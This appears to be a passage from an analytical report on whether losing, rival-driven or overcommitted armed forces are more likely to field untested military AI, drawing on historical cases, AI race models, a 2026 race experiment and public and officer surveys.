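Officers are cautious partly because they want any weapon to work and want to decide when to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz uses both points to argue that nuclear powers may be slower to automate than many people fear. He notes that doubts about whether tests can fully validate AI in critical systems are already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also want to make the decision to escalate themselves. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers, said that he wanted a crew aboard the future B-21 and that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

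The argument from effectiveness is weaker for conventional forces. Developers of nuclear warning software have no real attacks to train it on, and one false alarm could be catastrophic. A unit using drone software sees how it performs every day and can stop using it after a bad week. The unit should therefore need less persuading to try the software, and its caution should fade sooner if the software works.

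The argument from control applies to some weapons more than others. Gunners lose control of a shell as soon as they fire it, and few commanders worry about that. They have more reason to worry about a long-range missile that could hit a foreign capital, an air-defence battery near friendly aircraft, or a drone that could break a ceasefire the losing side badly needs. Sometimes the alternative to AI offers little control either. In an interview in Texas National Security Review, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz says that people should ask of a new system, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" If jamming has been bringing down piloted drones, they may not have been doing the job very well.

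Soldiers' distrust probably carries over better. Horowitz cites survey research from about a decade ago in which troops calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Those troops would be close to where the bombs fell. He uses the Union Army's slowness to adopt repeating rifles to show that distrusting a technology that already works can harm a force. Early accidents can also turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology.

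But secure forces also want weapons that work and stay under control. These preferences explain why armed forces are often cautious, but not why danger would make them more cautious. Explaining that requires something that changes as a force gets weaker.

### Small reserves and little time to train

As a force gets weaker, it loses a larger share of what it has left with each mistake. If faulty tracking software wastes ten interceptor missiles on decoys, an army with 1,000 interceptors loses 1 per cent of its stock, while an army with 40 loses a quarter. If the same software shoots down a friendly fighter, an air force with 200 fighters loses half a per cent of them, while one with ten loses a tenth. R is higher for the weaker force because the same failure does it more harm, even if k is the same for both. That is a reason to keep unproven software away from the last interceptors, but not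 from spare drones.

Training is another problem, even if the system works perfectly. Suppose a drone crew hits one vehicle a day, and a new system would raise that to 1.2 after a ten-day course. The crew gives up ten hits during the course and needs another 50 days to make them up. The army should send the crew only if it expects both the crew and the front to last more than 60 days. A winning army can rotate crews through courses behind the lines, but a retreating one gives up ground while they are away.

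In Texas National Security Review, Horowitz says he and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. If an army can spare only two days for training, the course might be worse than none, because it might turn useful distrust into automation bias.

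This argument does not apply to AI that reduces the need for training. If a novice pilot needs weeks to learn to hit a moving vehicle, but could learn in two days with software that guides the last part of the flight, a force short of time has a reason to adopt the software. A retreating force should be slowest to adopt systems that require new skills or a new way of organising units, and much less reluctant to adopt those that make existing jobs easier.

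### Front-line improvisation and cheap systems

Front-line units may improvise even while headquarters becomes rigid. A new missile needs a budget and a factory, but a unit with a workshop can alter a drone or load different software without approval from headquarters. If the army expects to lose, this would become easier with the loosening of control that Staw and colleagues predicted. Procurement records could then suggest that a force was becoming more cautious even as its units took more risks. But threat rigidity affects individuals too, and soldiers are more likely to invent something in a workshop behind the lines than in a trench under attack.

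Cheap systems weaken the argument from effectiveness, because commanders do not need every one to work. Suppose a missile costs 100,000 dollars and hits nine times in ten, while a drone costs 1,000 dollars and hits once in ten. Each hit costs about 111,000 dollars with the missile and 10,000 dollars with the drone. If the two do similar damage, a commander who cares about results should buy the drones, although nine out of ten will fail. Frequent failure is no longer a reason for caution if a failure wastes only a cheap drone.

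However, a 1,000-dollar drone that mistakenly strikes a friendly trench kills as many soldiers as an expensive one with the same warhead. The argument that danger makes forces cautious is therefore weak for disposable weapons that mostly miss, but stronger for weapons that may hit friendly troops, use up scarce equipment or widen the war.

### Predictions that differ from the gambling argument

If March and Shapira are right, a losing force should loosen its standards for AI after early setbacks, then tighten them once commanders fear for the army's survival, even though the chance of victory is still falling. If forces instead gamble because they have little left to lose, their standards should keep loosening as defeat approaches. A force that tested less and less until it collapsed would therefore be evidence against March and Shapira's account, unless its leaders had already stopped believing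 that anything could save it.

The two positions also differ on the effect of foreign aid. On the gambling argument, aid should make a losing force more careful, because better prospects give it more to lose. In the model, aid moves the survival point further away, so a force that was thinking only about survival may become bolder. Aid that includes new equipment or training would complicate the comparison, because it would also change how well the systems worked.

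Budgets and orders can also help test whether a force is rigid or gambling. A rigid force should cut experimental projects before familiar weapons, move decisions about autonomous functions up the chain of command, and withdraw a system after an accident involving friendly troops. A gambling force should protect its most promising experiments and let junior commanders switch on autonomous functions. After such an accident, it might keep using the system as long as it still offered a chance of avoiding defeat.

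Audia and Greve distinguish managers who cannot come up with risky options from those who see them but prefer safety. If a force holds back from using military AI, an ally could help show which reason applies by offering the force a finished but lightly tested system. Commanders who had never thought of using such a system might accept it, while those trying to preserve what was left of their army would probably turn it down.

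## The case that rivalry, overcommitment and overconfidence matter more than defeat

Gambling and threat rigidity are both responses to danger, but armed forces also cut corners when they face very little danger. In April 2000 a V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, crashed and killed 19 servicemembers. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic problem that later caused the crash. The United States was at peace and no other country came close to it in military strength, so fear of defeat cannot explain why the other 70 tests were skipped.

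If secure forces often take such risks, impending defeat may be a poor predictor of which forces will field immature AI. Secure forces might rush because they fear a competitor, have taken on more missions than they have the means to carry out, or mistakenly believe a system is ready.

### Fear of a competitor

Scharre thinks countries can frighten each other into rushing, but he does not think there is an AI arms race. The definition he uses requires military spending to grow by more than about 10 per cent a year, and AI research made up only about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in fiscal year 2020. According to Rodriguez's summary of a later interview, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" between the United States and China.

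Rivals can push each other to accept more risk from military AI through what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". An army that expects to face such machines has a reason to automate, which gives its rivals a reason to automate further. All of them could end up with less control over their own weapons and no advantage over each other.

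The same fear can shorten testing. Scharre warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side puts systems into service before it finishes testing them because it expects the other to field its own first. The other side need not be ahead. Germany's interest in poison gas during the First World War grew partly from fear of French work on it, and gas increased the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

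Competition mainly changes G, the military gain from a system. Suppose a system is worth ten points to the first country that fields it and two points to the second. Without a rival, a year of tests only delays the system by a year. If a rival is likely to finish within that year, the same tests could reduce the system's value to the country by eight points, so the country might skip them even though it cares about failures as much as before. Hegseth was making a claim about G when he said of military AI that "speed wins", as quoted in Lawfare. Scharre's warning that competition may make militaries "more willing to accept risk than they might otherwise be" would fit either a rise in G or a fall in k.

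Armed forces also want weapons that work, which discourages such haste. Equipment built to military specifications is often tougher than its commercial equivalent, even if that makes it bulkier or harder to use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz adds that the danger of haste depends largely on how fast the technology improves. If AI becomes reliable quickly, haste will do less harm, and if it improves very slowly, militaries will probably see that it is not ready. He expects the most danger in between, when a system is good enough to excite people but still has serious faults.

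Scharre accepts that militaries want safe systems but doubts that this is enough. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents overall caused nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. He calls this "business as usual". But the figures cover accidents of every kind, so they are better evidence that militaries tolerate danger than that they will accept untested weapons.

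The F-35 fighter is a more relevant example of how a slow bureaucracy can still rush the step that matters most for safety. The aircraft took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon started production before the first test flight.

### Deadlines that come from the budget

The Osprey is weak evidence about foreign competition, because the pressure came from inside the Pentagon. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article about American weapons programmes, helps explain why. In peacetime, defeat in battle is a remote possibility, but a budget cut may be imminent. The services compete for the same money, and a manager who is candid about problems may lose the programme before anyone can fix them.

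A manager whose programme faces cancellation is in much the same position as the leader of a losing war. Missing the deadline could end the programme, and so could a bad test result, so the manager has little to lose by skipping the test. Such a gamble can happen in the most secure country in the world, because it is the programme that is at risk and not the country. (The Osprey survived. The Pentagon persisted with it through four crashes during development, which killed 30 servicemembers in all.)

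That leaves little direct evidence that foreign competition shortens military testing in peacetime. Scharre also thinks the rush to beat other companies may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. But a company can lose its customers to a competitor within a year or two, whereas a country at peace may not suffer from fielding a weapon late. Scharre expects the danger to become particularly acute in wartime, which brings him closer to those who expect threatened forces to take more risk.

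### More missions than means

A force can also lack the money to meet its commitments. In *Dangerous Changes*, Kuo (2022) argues that innovation can weaken armed forces rather than strengthen them. He argues that this is most likely when a state is overextended, because the gap between its commitments and resources leads it to cannibalise existing capabilities without clear evidence that the new ones work.

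*Military Magic*, Kuo's doctoral dissertation, sets out the process. A service's missions grow while its resources shrink. Its senior officers cannot meet these commitments with existing methods, so they gamble on a radically new capability and give up traditional ones to pay for it. The service later discovers that the new capability cannot accomplish its missions alone, and that losing the old ones has left it vulnerable. Its combat units then have to recover the older methods.

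Suppose an army can meet three-quarters of its commitments with its current equipment. It could sell that equipment and buy autonomous drones, which would let it meet all its commitments if the drones worked but only a quarter if they didn't. If the drones have a 60 per cent chance of working, the army would meet 70 per cent of its commitments on average, compared with 75 per cent now. But if officers have to promise the government that they can meet every commitment, they can make that promise only if they buy the drones.

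In this example, most of the harm comes from selling the old equipment. If the army could afford the drones without selling anything, it could still meet three-quarters of its commitments after a failure, as before. Overcommitment therefore makes a gamble more tempting and failure worse, because the force no longer has anything to fall back on. Testing only the drones would not reveal this second effect.

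### British tanks in the desert

Kuo's main case is the British army between the world wars. Britain came out of the First World War with a larger empire to police and soon cut its military spending heavily. It was also a pioneer of armoured warfare. In 1927 the army set up the Experimental Mechanised Force, the first armoured formation of its kind, to work out how tanks and other vehicles should fight. Tuck (2023), who summarises Kuo's argument, describes a forward-looking doctrine based on manoeuvre and innovative training exercises. But this way of fighting proved largely unsuited to the war in North Africa in 1941 and 1942, because it relied too much on tanks and too little on combined arms, the use of tanks, infantry and artillery together.

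In the desert, British tanks repeatedly attacked without enough infantry and artillery support, and German anti-tank guns destroyed many of them. The Germans used their tanks and guns together. By the second battle of El Alamein, in late 1942, the British were using massed artillery and infantry to open a way for their tanks. This fits Kuo's prediction that units will have to recover older methods.

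The German army was also innovating in armoured warfare, so innovation alone cannot explain the British failure. Germany's military budget grew enormously after 1933, and the army could add tank divisions without dismantling everything else. It kept much that was old, and Tuck points out that it used more horses in the Second World War than the British army had in the First.

Germany does not fit the theory perfectly, however. Until the 1930s, the Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men, who could hardly have defended the country against France. Much of the thinking behind the later tank divisions dates from those years, when Germany's means fell far short of its needs. But the treaty also banned tanks, so the army could not have bet everything on them.

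Historians also disagree about what went wrong in Britain. Basil Liddell Hart, a British writer who campaigned for tanks, blamed conservative generals for holding them back, and the army did disband the Experimental Mechanised Force after only two years. Unreliable tanks and the decision to send troops to Greece in 1941 also contributed to failure in the desert campaign. The British had routed a much larger but weaker Italian army in the same desert only a few months earlier, and the problem with their methods became clear only when they faced a stronger opponent.

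Kuo's dissertation also covers the United States after 1945, a useful case because the country had just won a world war and still faced a gap between its missions and its means. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, the United States had shrunk its armed forces by some 85 per cent by 1947 but still needed to make credible commitments in Europe and Asia. Kuo compares how the US Navy and Air Force developed strategic air warfare from 1945 to 1950 with how each then performed in Korea. The Air Force had concentrated on long-range nuclear bombing and had to relearn much about supporting troops on the ground.

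Some of the same signs are visible today. Janes reported in 2022 that the British parliament's defence committee had criticised plans to retire equipment before replacing it and to rely on untested technology to make up for smaller forces. *Can Technology Solve the UK Military's Problems?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the government treats technology as a panacea when it should cut its commitments. *The Next National Defense Strategy* describes a US planning crisis in which the costs of the country's goals are rising faster than the means it seems willing to provide. Kuo's theory would put both countries at risk of fielding unsafe AI, though none of this proves that either will.

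The risk Kuo describes is broader than unreliability, since a tank can run perfectly and still be useless without infantry beside it. Andrews and Macdonald (2016) raise a similar concern in *Five Costs of Military Innovation*. They feared that the Pentagon's plans for high-tech weapons would let the skills it had built up in fighting insurgents wither. An overcommitted force that replaced its gunners with autonomous drones could therefore suffer even if the drones worked as designed, because they might not be able to do everything the gunners had done.

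### Risks that a force does not see

A force may also field a bad system because it thinks the system is good. Horowitz describes three periods in a technology's life. In the first, the automation bias period, people overrate the technology and become less likely to look for its errors. In the trust gap period, they distrust it while it keeps improving, and in the calibrated period, they judge it accurately.

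These stages resemble the Gartner hype cycle, a model used in business to describe how expectations of a new technology rise and fall. Horowitz points out that some technologies skip the early excitement. DVD players, for instance, improved steadily, and expectations rose with them. He also calls his graph notional, so it cannot show how long a force will spend in each stage. An army could be in two stages at once if its engineers knew a system's limits while its generals still believed the sales claims.

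An American test of software for recognising surface-to-surface missiles shows how large the error can be. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reports that developers trained the software on images of a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. Another military recognition system, trained on how people normally walk, missed a squad of marines who approached while turning somersaults, hiding under cardboard boxes and holding a small tree in front of them.

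A careful commander might refuse to use any system that is wrong more than one time in five. If this commander took the missile software's 90 per cent confidence at face value, it would seem to pass easily, with about ten errors in every hundred identifications. In the new conditions, it would make about 75 errors per hundred. The commander's mistake would be in the estimate of R, and k would have been high all along, though an outsider might conclude that the commander was reckless.

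Failing to see a risk calls for a different remedy than accepting one. Better tests and training should help a commander who has overestimated a system, but they will do little to stop one who knows the failure rate and thinks the gamble is worthwhile. One way to tell the two commanders apart is to show each of them the true failure rate and see who withdraws the system.

Some cases fall between accepting a risk and missing it. The Osprey's managers knew that they had not finished the tests, but they could not know what the remaining ones would have found. As Scharre says, engineers working on new technologies are "flying in the dark". Choosing to move on without finishing the tests was closer to accepting a risk, because the managers could have found out more. Scharre adds that institutions can also distort their own perception of risk, as some researchers believe happened before the Challenger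 space shuttle exploded in 1986.

Secure forces may be especially prone to overconfidence because they get little practice at fighting. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that commercial success may be a poor guide to how AI will perform in war. Businesses can give their systems plenty of data and many chances to learn, but wars are rare and confusing. A peacetime army may therefore judge AI by how it performs in the conditions that suit it best, while an army in combat finds out much sooner when a system does not work.

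However, people who badly want a weapon to work are easier to convince that it will. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* says that people ask "Can I believe this?" of welcome news and "Must I believe this?" of unwelcome news. In the 1980s Caspar Weinberger, the American defense secretary, dismissed possible problems with a shield against Soviet missiles by calling it "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions". The programme cost tens of billions of dollars and never deployed a defensive weapon. A government that is losing a war has an even stronger motive to believe in its new weapons, so defeat could make a force overconfident as well as desperate.

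Overconfidence can also end in a cancelled programme rather than an accident. The US Navy spent about 500 million dollars over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives, before cancelling it in 2021. The barrels wore out quickly, which nobody could overlook, and ships could not supply enough power. Faults are easier to overlook in software that works well in a demonstration but reports high confidence in wrong answers elsewhere. Overconfidence may therefore be harder to correct with AI than past weapons programmes suggest.

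### Is overcommitment a kind of strategic pressure?

Military commitments are often promises to fight if necessary. An army that cannot keep them all might have to abandon an ally or lose a war, and officers who know this have reason to fear defeat. To that extent, overcommitment is a form of strategic pressure, and Kuo's officers resemble the losing leaders who gamble for resurrection. Rivalry overlaps with strategic pressure more directly, because falling behind a competitor's technology already counts as a form of it.

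But a state can be overcommitted without being afraid of any particular enemy. When Britain began its armoured experiments in the 1920s, its government did not expect a major war for at least ten years, but its army had too many duties and too little money. By the late 1930s, Britain was both overcommitted and afraid of Germany, so its choices in those years cannot show which mattered more.

Changes during a war could help to separate the effects of defeat from those of overcommitment. Suppose an army loses a province, gives up its overseas missions and receives generous funding to defend what is left. It may be closer to defeat, but the gap between its missions and its means has narrowed. If Kuo is right, the army should be less inclined to bet on unproven systems, but if forces gamble because they are losing, it should be more inclined to. The predictions are reversed for a victorious army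 that has to occupy the defeated country while its budget shrinks.

Overcommitted states also usually have years to test a new system, and they can drop some of their missions, as RUSI recommends for Britain. An army whose front is collapsing has neither option. It may, however, be able to gamble by switching on autonomous software while keeping all its existing weapons. That would be consistent with gambling for resurrection, but it would not be the stripping of older capabilities that Kuo describes.

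Overconfidence differs most from the gambling argument because it can arise without any pressure. In the earlier worked example, the losing force had a threshold of 25 per cent and the leading force had one of 75 per cent. If both believe that a system works 80 per cent of the time, both will field it. If tests then show that it works only 40 per cent of the time, the leading force should withdraw it, but the losing force should keep using it.

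## What models and experiments show about falling behind

An army that is losing a war is usually also short of money, time and reliable information, so it is hard to tell whether losing itself or one of these shortages leads it to field an unproven weapon. A mathematical model can isolate the effect of one side's position in a race, and an experiment can put people in that position and pay them according to their choices. Neither closely resembles a war, but if being behind by itself makes people take more risks, the effect should be easiest to see in these simpler settings.

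In the models, being behind leads to more risk-taking under some conditions and less under others. A recent experiment found a weaker effect than its paper's title suggests, and surveys about military AI have barely covered losing.

### Why some laggards cut corners and others give up

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagined teams racing to build a powerful AI. A team could go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and the team with the best performance always won. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe added a choice closer to the one a general faces, whether to use a risky technology now or wait to understand it better.

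In one model, two states compete for a technology that would give the winner a large advantage. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster that harms both sides, such as an accidental war. The laggard is the state with less technical knowledge. Enmity is how bad a state thinks the other's victory would be.

A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how these factors interact. Each side loses 100 points in a disaster and E points if its rival wins, where E is the level of enmity. A capable laggard that waits has a 10 per cent chance of catching up and winning safely; otherwise the rival wins. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing to the rival. On average, it loses 0.9E points by waiting and 10 + 0.6E points by deploying,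 so deploying is better when E is above about 33.

A hopeless laggard has no chance of winning if it waits and only a 2 per cent chance if it deploys, and deploying carries the same 10 per cent chance of disaster. If disaster is a loss of 100 and the rival's victory a loss of E, the expected loss is E from waiting and 10 + 0.88E from deploying. The laggard should deploy only if E is above about 83, which would make the rival's victory nearly as bad as disaster, so most states in that position would give up.

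| Position | Enmity (E) | Cost of waiting | Cost of deploying now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laggard, rival mildly disliked | 20 | 18 | 22 | Wait |
| Capable laggard, rival hated | 60 | 54 | 46 | Deploy |
| Hopeless laggard, rival hated | 60 | 60 | 63 | Wait |
| Level with a hated rival | 60 | 30 | 46 | Wait |

In the last row, a state that has caught up has an even chance of winning if it waits. It no longer needs the gamble, so the danger falls. Stafford and his co-authors found the same result when the two states are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up. Helping a weaker state close the gap could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the two sides fear each other.

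All the states in the table weigh a disaster the same way. In the inequality G > k × R, enmity raises G, the gain from the system, and leaves k unchanged. The model can explain why a state that is behind might sensibly take more risk, but it cannot show whether being behind changes anyone's attitude to risk.

The hopeless laggard also behaves differently from the losing force in the earlier worked example, which was the most willing to gamble because it had so little to lose from a failure. An accidental war would hurt the laggard as much as anyone else. An army close to defeat might therefore gamble on targeting software that sometimes wastes a drone, but still refuse to automate long-range missiles that could bring another country into the war.

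### How safer technology can raise total risk

Making a dangerous technology safer can tempt a state to start using it. Suppose a state can deploy either a cautious or a powerful version of a system. The cautious version has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The powerful version has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. The rival wins in all other cases, which the state counts as a loss of 40 points (E = 40), compared with 100 for a disaster. The expected loss is about 29 points with the cautious version and 32 with the powerful one, so the state chooses the cautious version.

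Engineers then halve the powerful version's chance of disaster, to 10 per cent. Its average loss falls to 26 points, so the state switches to it. The switch raises the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 10, although nobody has become more reckless and the powerful version is safer than it was. If the engineers had cut its chance of disaster to 1 per cent, the switch would have made everyone safer.

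This is risk compensation, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits it to competitors that are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. With E at 60, the state in the example would have chosen the powerful version from the start, and the engineers would have halved the risk. A desperate force already using its most dangerous software may therefore be a better candidate for technical help than a calm one still holding back.

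Safety improvements also make the evidence harder to interpret. A force that adopts an autonomous weapon soon after such an improvement may cause more accidents, which a critic could easily mistake for a growing tolerance of risk. The force's earlier refusal to use the weapon at a higher failure rate would show otherwise.

### Close races and knowledge of the rival

A laggard's choice also depends on whether a small improvement could win the race, and on whether it knows how far behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied both factors by generalising the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each state starts with some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The winner then deploys the technology, and the chance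 of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

If the two states' performances are p₁ and p₂, the first wins with probability e^(m·p₁) / (e^(m·p₁) + e^(m·p₂)), where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99 per cent chance when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win the race.

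When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but may cut safety sharply to get ahead if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is less risky when both sides' capabilities are openly known than when they are secret, unless the race is highly decisive. When each state knows only its own capability, weaker states choose less safety because they have more reason to think they are behind.

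In the most extreme case, the better performer always wins and both sides know each other's capability. Enmity ranges from 0 to 1. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard chooses the leader's level multiplied by 1 minus enmity. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.1.

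The laggard is far more reckless than the leader, but it loses. The leader cuts its own safety just enough to stay in front, and the leader's technology then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the gap were 0.8, the leader could win with perfect safety. Here, a desperate laggard does most of its harm by pushing a stronger rival to cut safety, which fits the argument that secure forces rush because they fear a competitor.

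That result holds only if the winner alone deploys anything, but in a war both sides use their weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the eventual loser's choices affect the danger, and found that the larger this effect is, the more dangerous the race becomes. In such races, a laggard's recklessness harms people directly, and each side has less reason to be careful because the other may cause a disaster anyway.

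A state can also believe it is behind when it is ahead. In 1957 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how secrecy can make a race worse. They give one historical example for each combination of secrecy and distance between the rivals, so the examples don't test their model. Building too many missiles is also a different problem from building missiles without testing them properly.

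### The race experiment of 2026

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had participants play a race game for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Each player represented a company racing against another to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing what the other would choose. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points than Safe in that round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth two pounds, and players who tied shared the prize.

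Unsafe development put only the player who chose it at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

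Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. The second was that a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. In the rounds analysed, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64 per cent of the time.

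The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which researchers carry out after seeing some of the results. It can suggest new ideas but is a poor way to confirm them, because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find some that look convincing by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards to see whether a player's position in the race predicted their next choice.

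When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. In the fullest analysis, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, so a 50 per cent chance would become 57 per cent. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice. Without that control, the p-value was 0.113, which is not significant.

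The effect also depended on the player's own last move. Fernández Domingos and Han report coefficients that can be used to calculate how each extra step ahead changed the odds of choosing Unsafe in four situations.

| Previous round | Change in odds per step ahead, with first-round choice | Without first-round choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 26% lower | 21% lower |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 8% lower | 4% lower |
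| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 19% higher | 23% higher |
| Both players Unsafe | 23% higher | 28% higher |

Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again than players who were behind, which is the reverse of what the title suggests. In a simpler analysis that did not separate the four situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but that result was not significant either.

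One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so players who keep choosing it tend to end up in front partly because of that choice. A cleaner experiment would give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start and compare what the two did next.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be reckless. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe every time and collect the extra 1.4 points a round without risk. The game therefore had the same floor on losses as the gambling argument. Even if later experiments confirm that trailing players choose Unsafe more often, the reason may just be that losers can't suffer a setback, a protection that a beaten army rarely has.

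The opponent's last move predicted behaviour much better. When a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about level, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by more than 80 per cent. The result was significant in both full analyses, though it too is exploratory. It suggests that people match a rival's risk-taking, which they could do whether they are winning or losing.

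Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players imitate successful strategies, and it roughly reproduced how often people chose Unsafe in the three groups. Two of its four strategies copy the opponent's last move, and the other two never change moves. None responds to being behind, so the simulation cannot support the part of the title about being behind.

The experiment is at best suggestive evidence that losing makes people take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han state that their main findings are exploratory and that one round's choice may not have caused the next. They also point out that every player faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. The paper's title overstates the findings, because "Drives" claims a cause and "Falling Behind" leaves out the condition that the player had just chosen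 Safe.

### Threat and public support for autonomous weapons

Researchers use survey experiments to ask more directly about weapons. They give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a situation and compare their answers. This lets them change one detail at a time, which is impossible in a real war, but respondents risk nothing by being wrong.

In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55 per cent opposed fully autonomous weapons (Carpenter, 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*). Opposition was highest among active-duty troops. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that others were developing them, and more willing to use them when this would protect American soldiers.

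In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favour autonomous weapons. This is a good objection to treating the results as a measure of general public opinion. It matters less for threatened forces, which face those conditions. But they also have to consider what happens when the weapon fails, and a survey that mentions only the benefits will exaggerate how much risk people would accept.

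More recent polling is consistent with Horowitz's results. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, of whom 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country were building them, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent.

But people may support such weapons for reasons other than fear. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey experiment with 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Since an ally's weapons are not a threat, some respondents may have taken the news as a sign that the technology was normal or effective. News of foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so some respondents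 may have wanted their country to keep up while still wanting limits for everyone.

The risk of error has a clearer effect. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, surveyed 999 US citizens and gave them differing information about autonomous weapons. People who initially disliked the weapons came to favour them when told they were less likely to hit the wrong target than weapons under human control. Reminders about who would be responsible for mistakes, or about the indignity of being killed by a machine, made little difference.

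Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka later ran a preregistered experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the results. The researchers varied the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk changed opinions in much the same way in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support for autonomous weapons was higher overall in China.

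Respondents were no less demanding when the enemy was an aggressive state than when it was a terrorist group, even though an aggressive state is generally more dangerous to a country's survival. They may have assumed that their country would win in either case. These surveys all concern conventional weapons, not automated nuclear launch, and none told respondents that their own side was losing.

A better test would vary the state of the war and the error rate together. Suppose doubling a weapon's error rate lowers support for it by 20 percentage points when the respondent's country is winning. If support falls by only 5 points when the country is losing, people have become more tolerant of error. If it still falls by 20 points but from a higher starting level, they probably just see more value in the weapon.

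### What officers trust

Officers decide how to use these weapons, and some will have to stand near them. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and future generals and admirals will come from this group. Each officer read about a large war against an enemy of similar strength, in which the US Army adopted a new AI technology. Lushenko varied nine details, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, and asked how much the officers trusted the technology.

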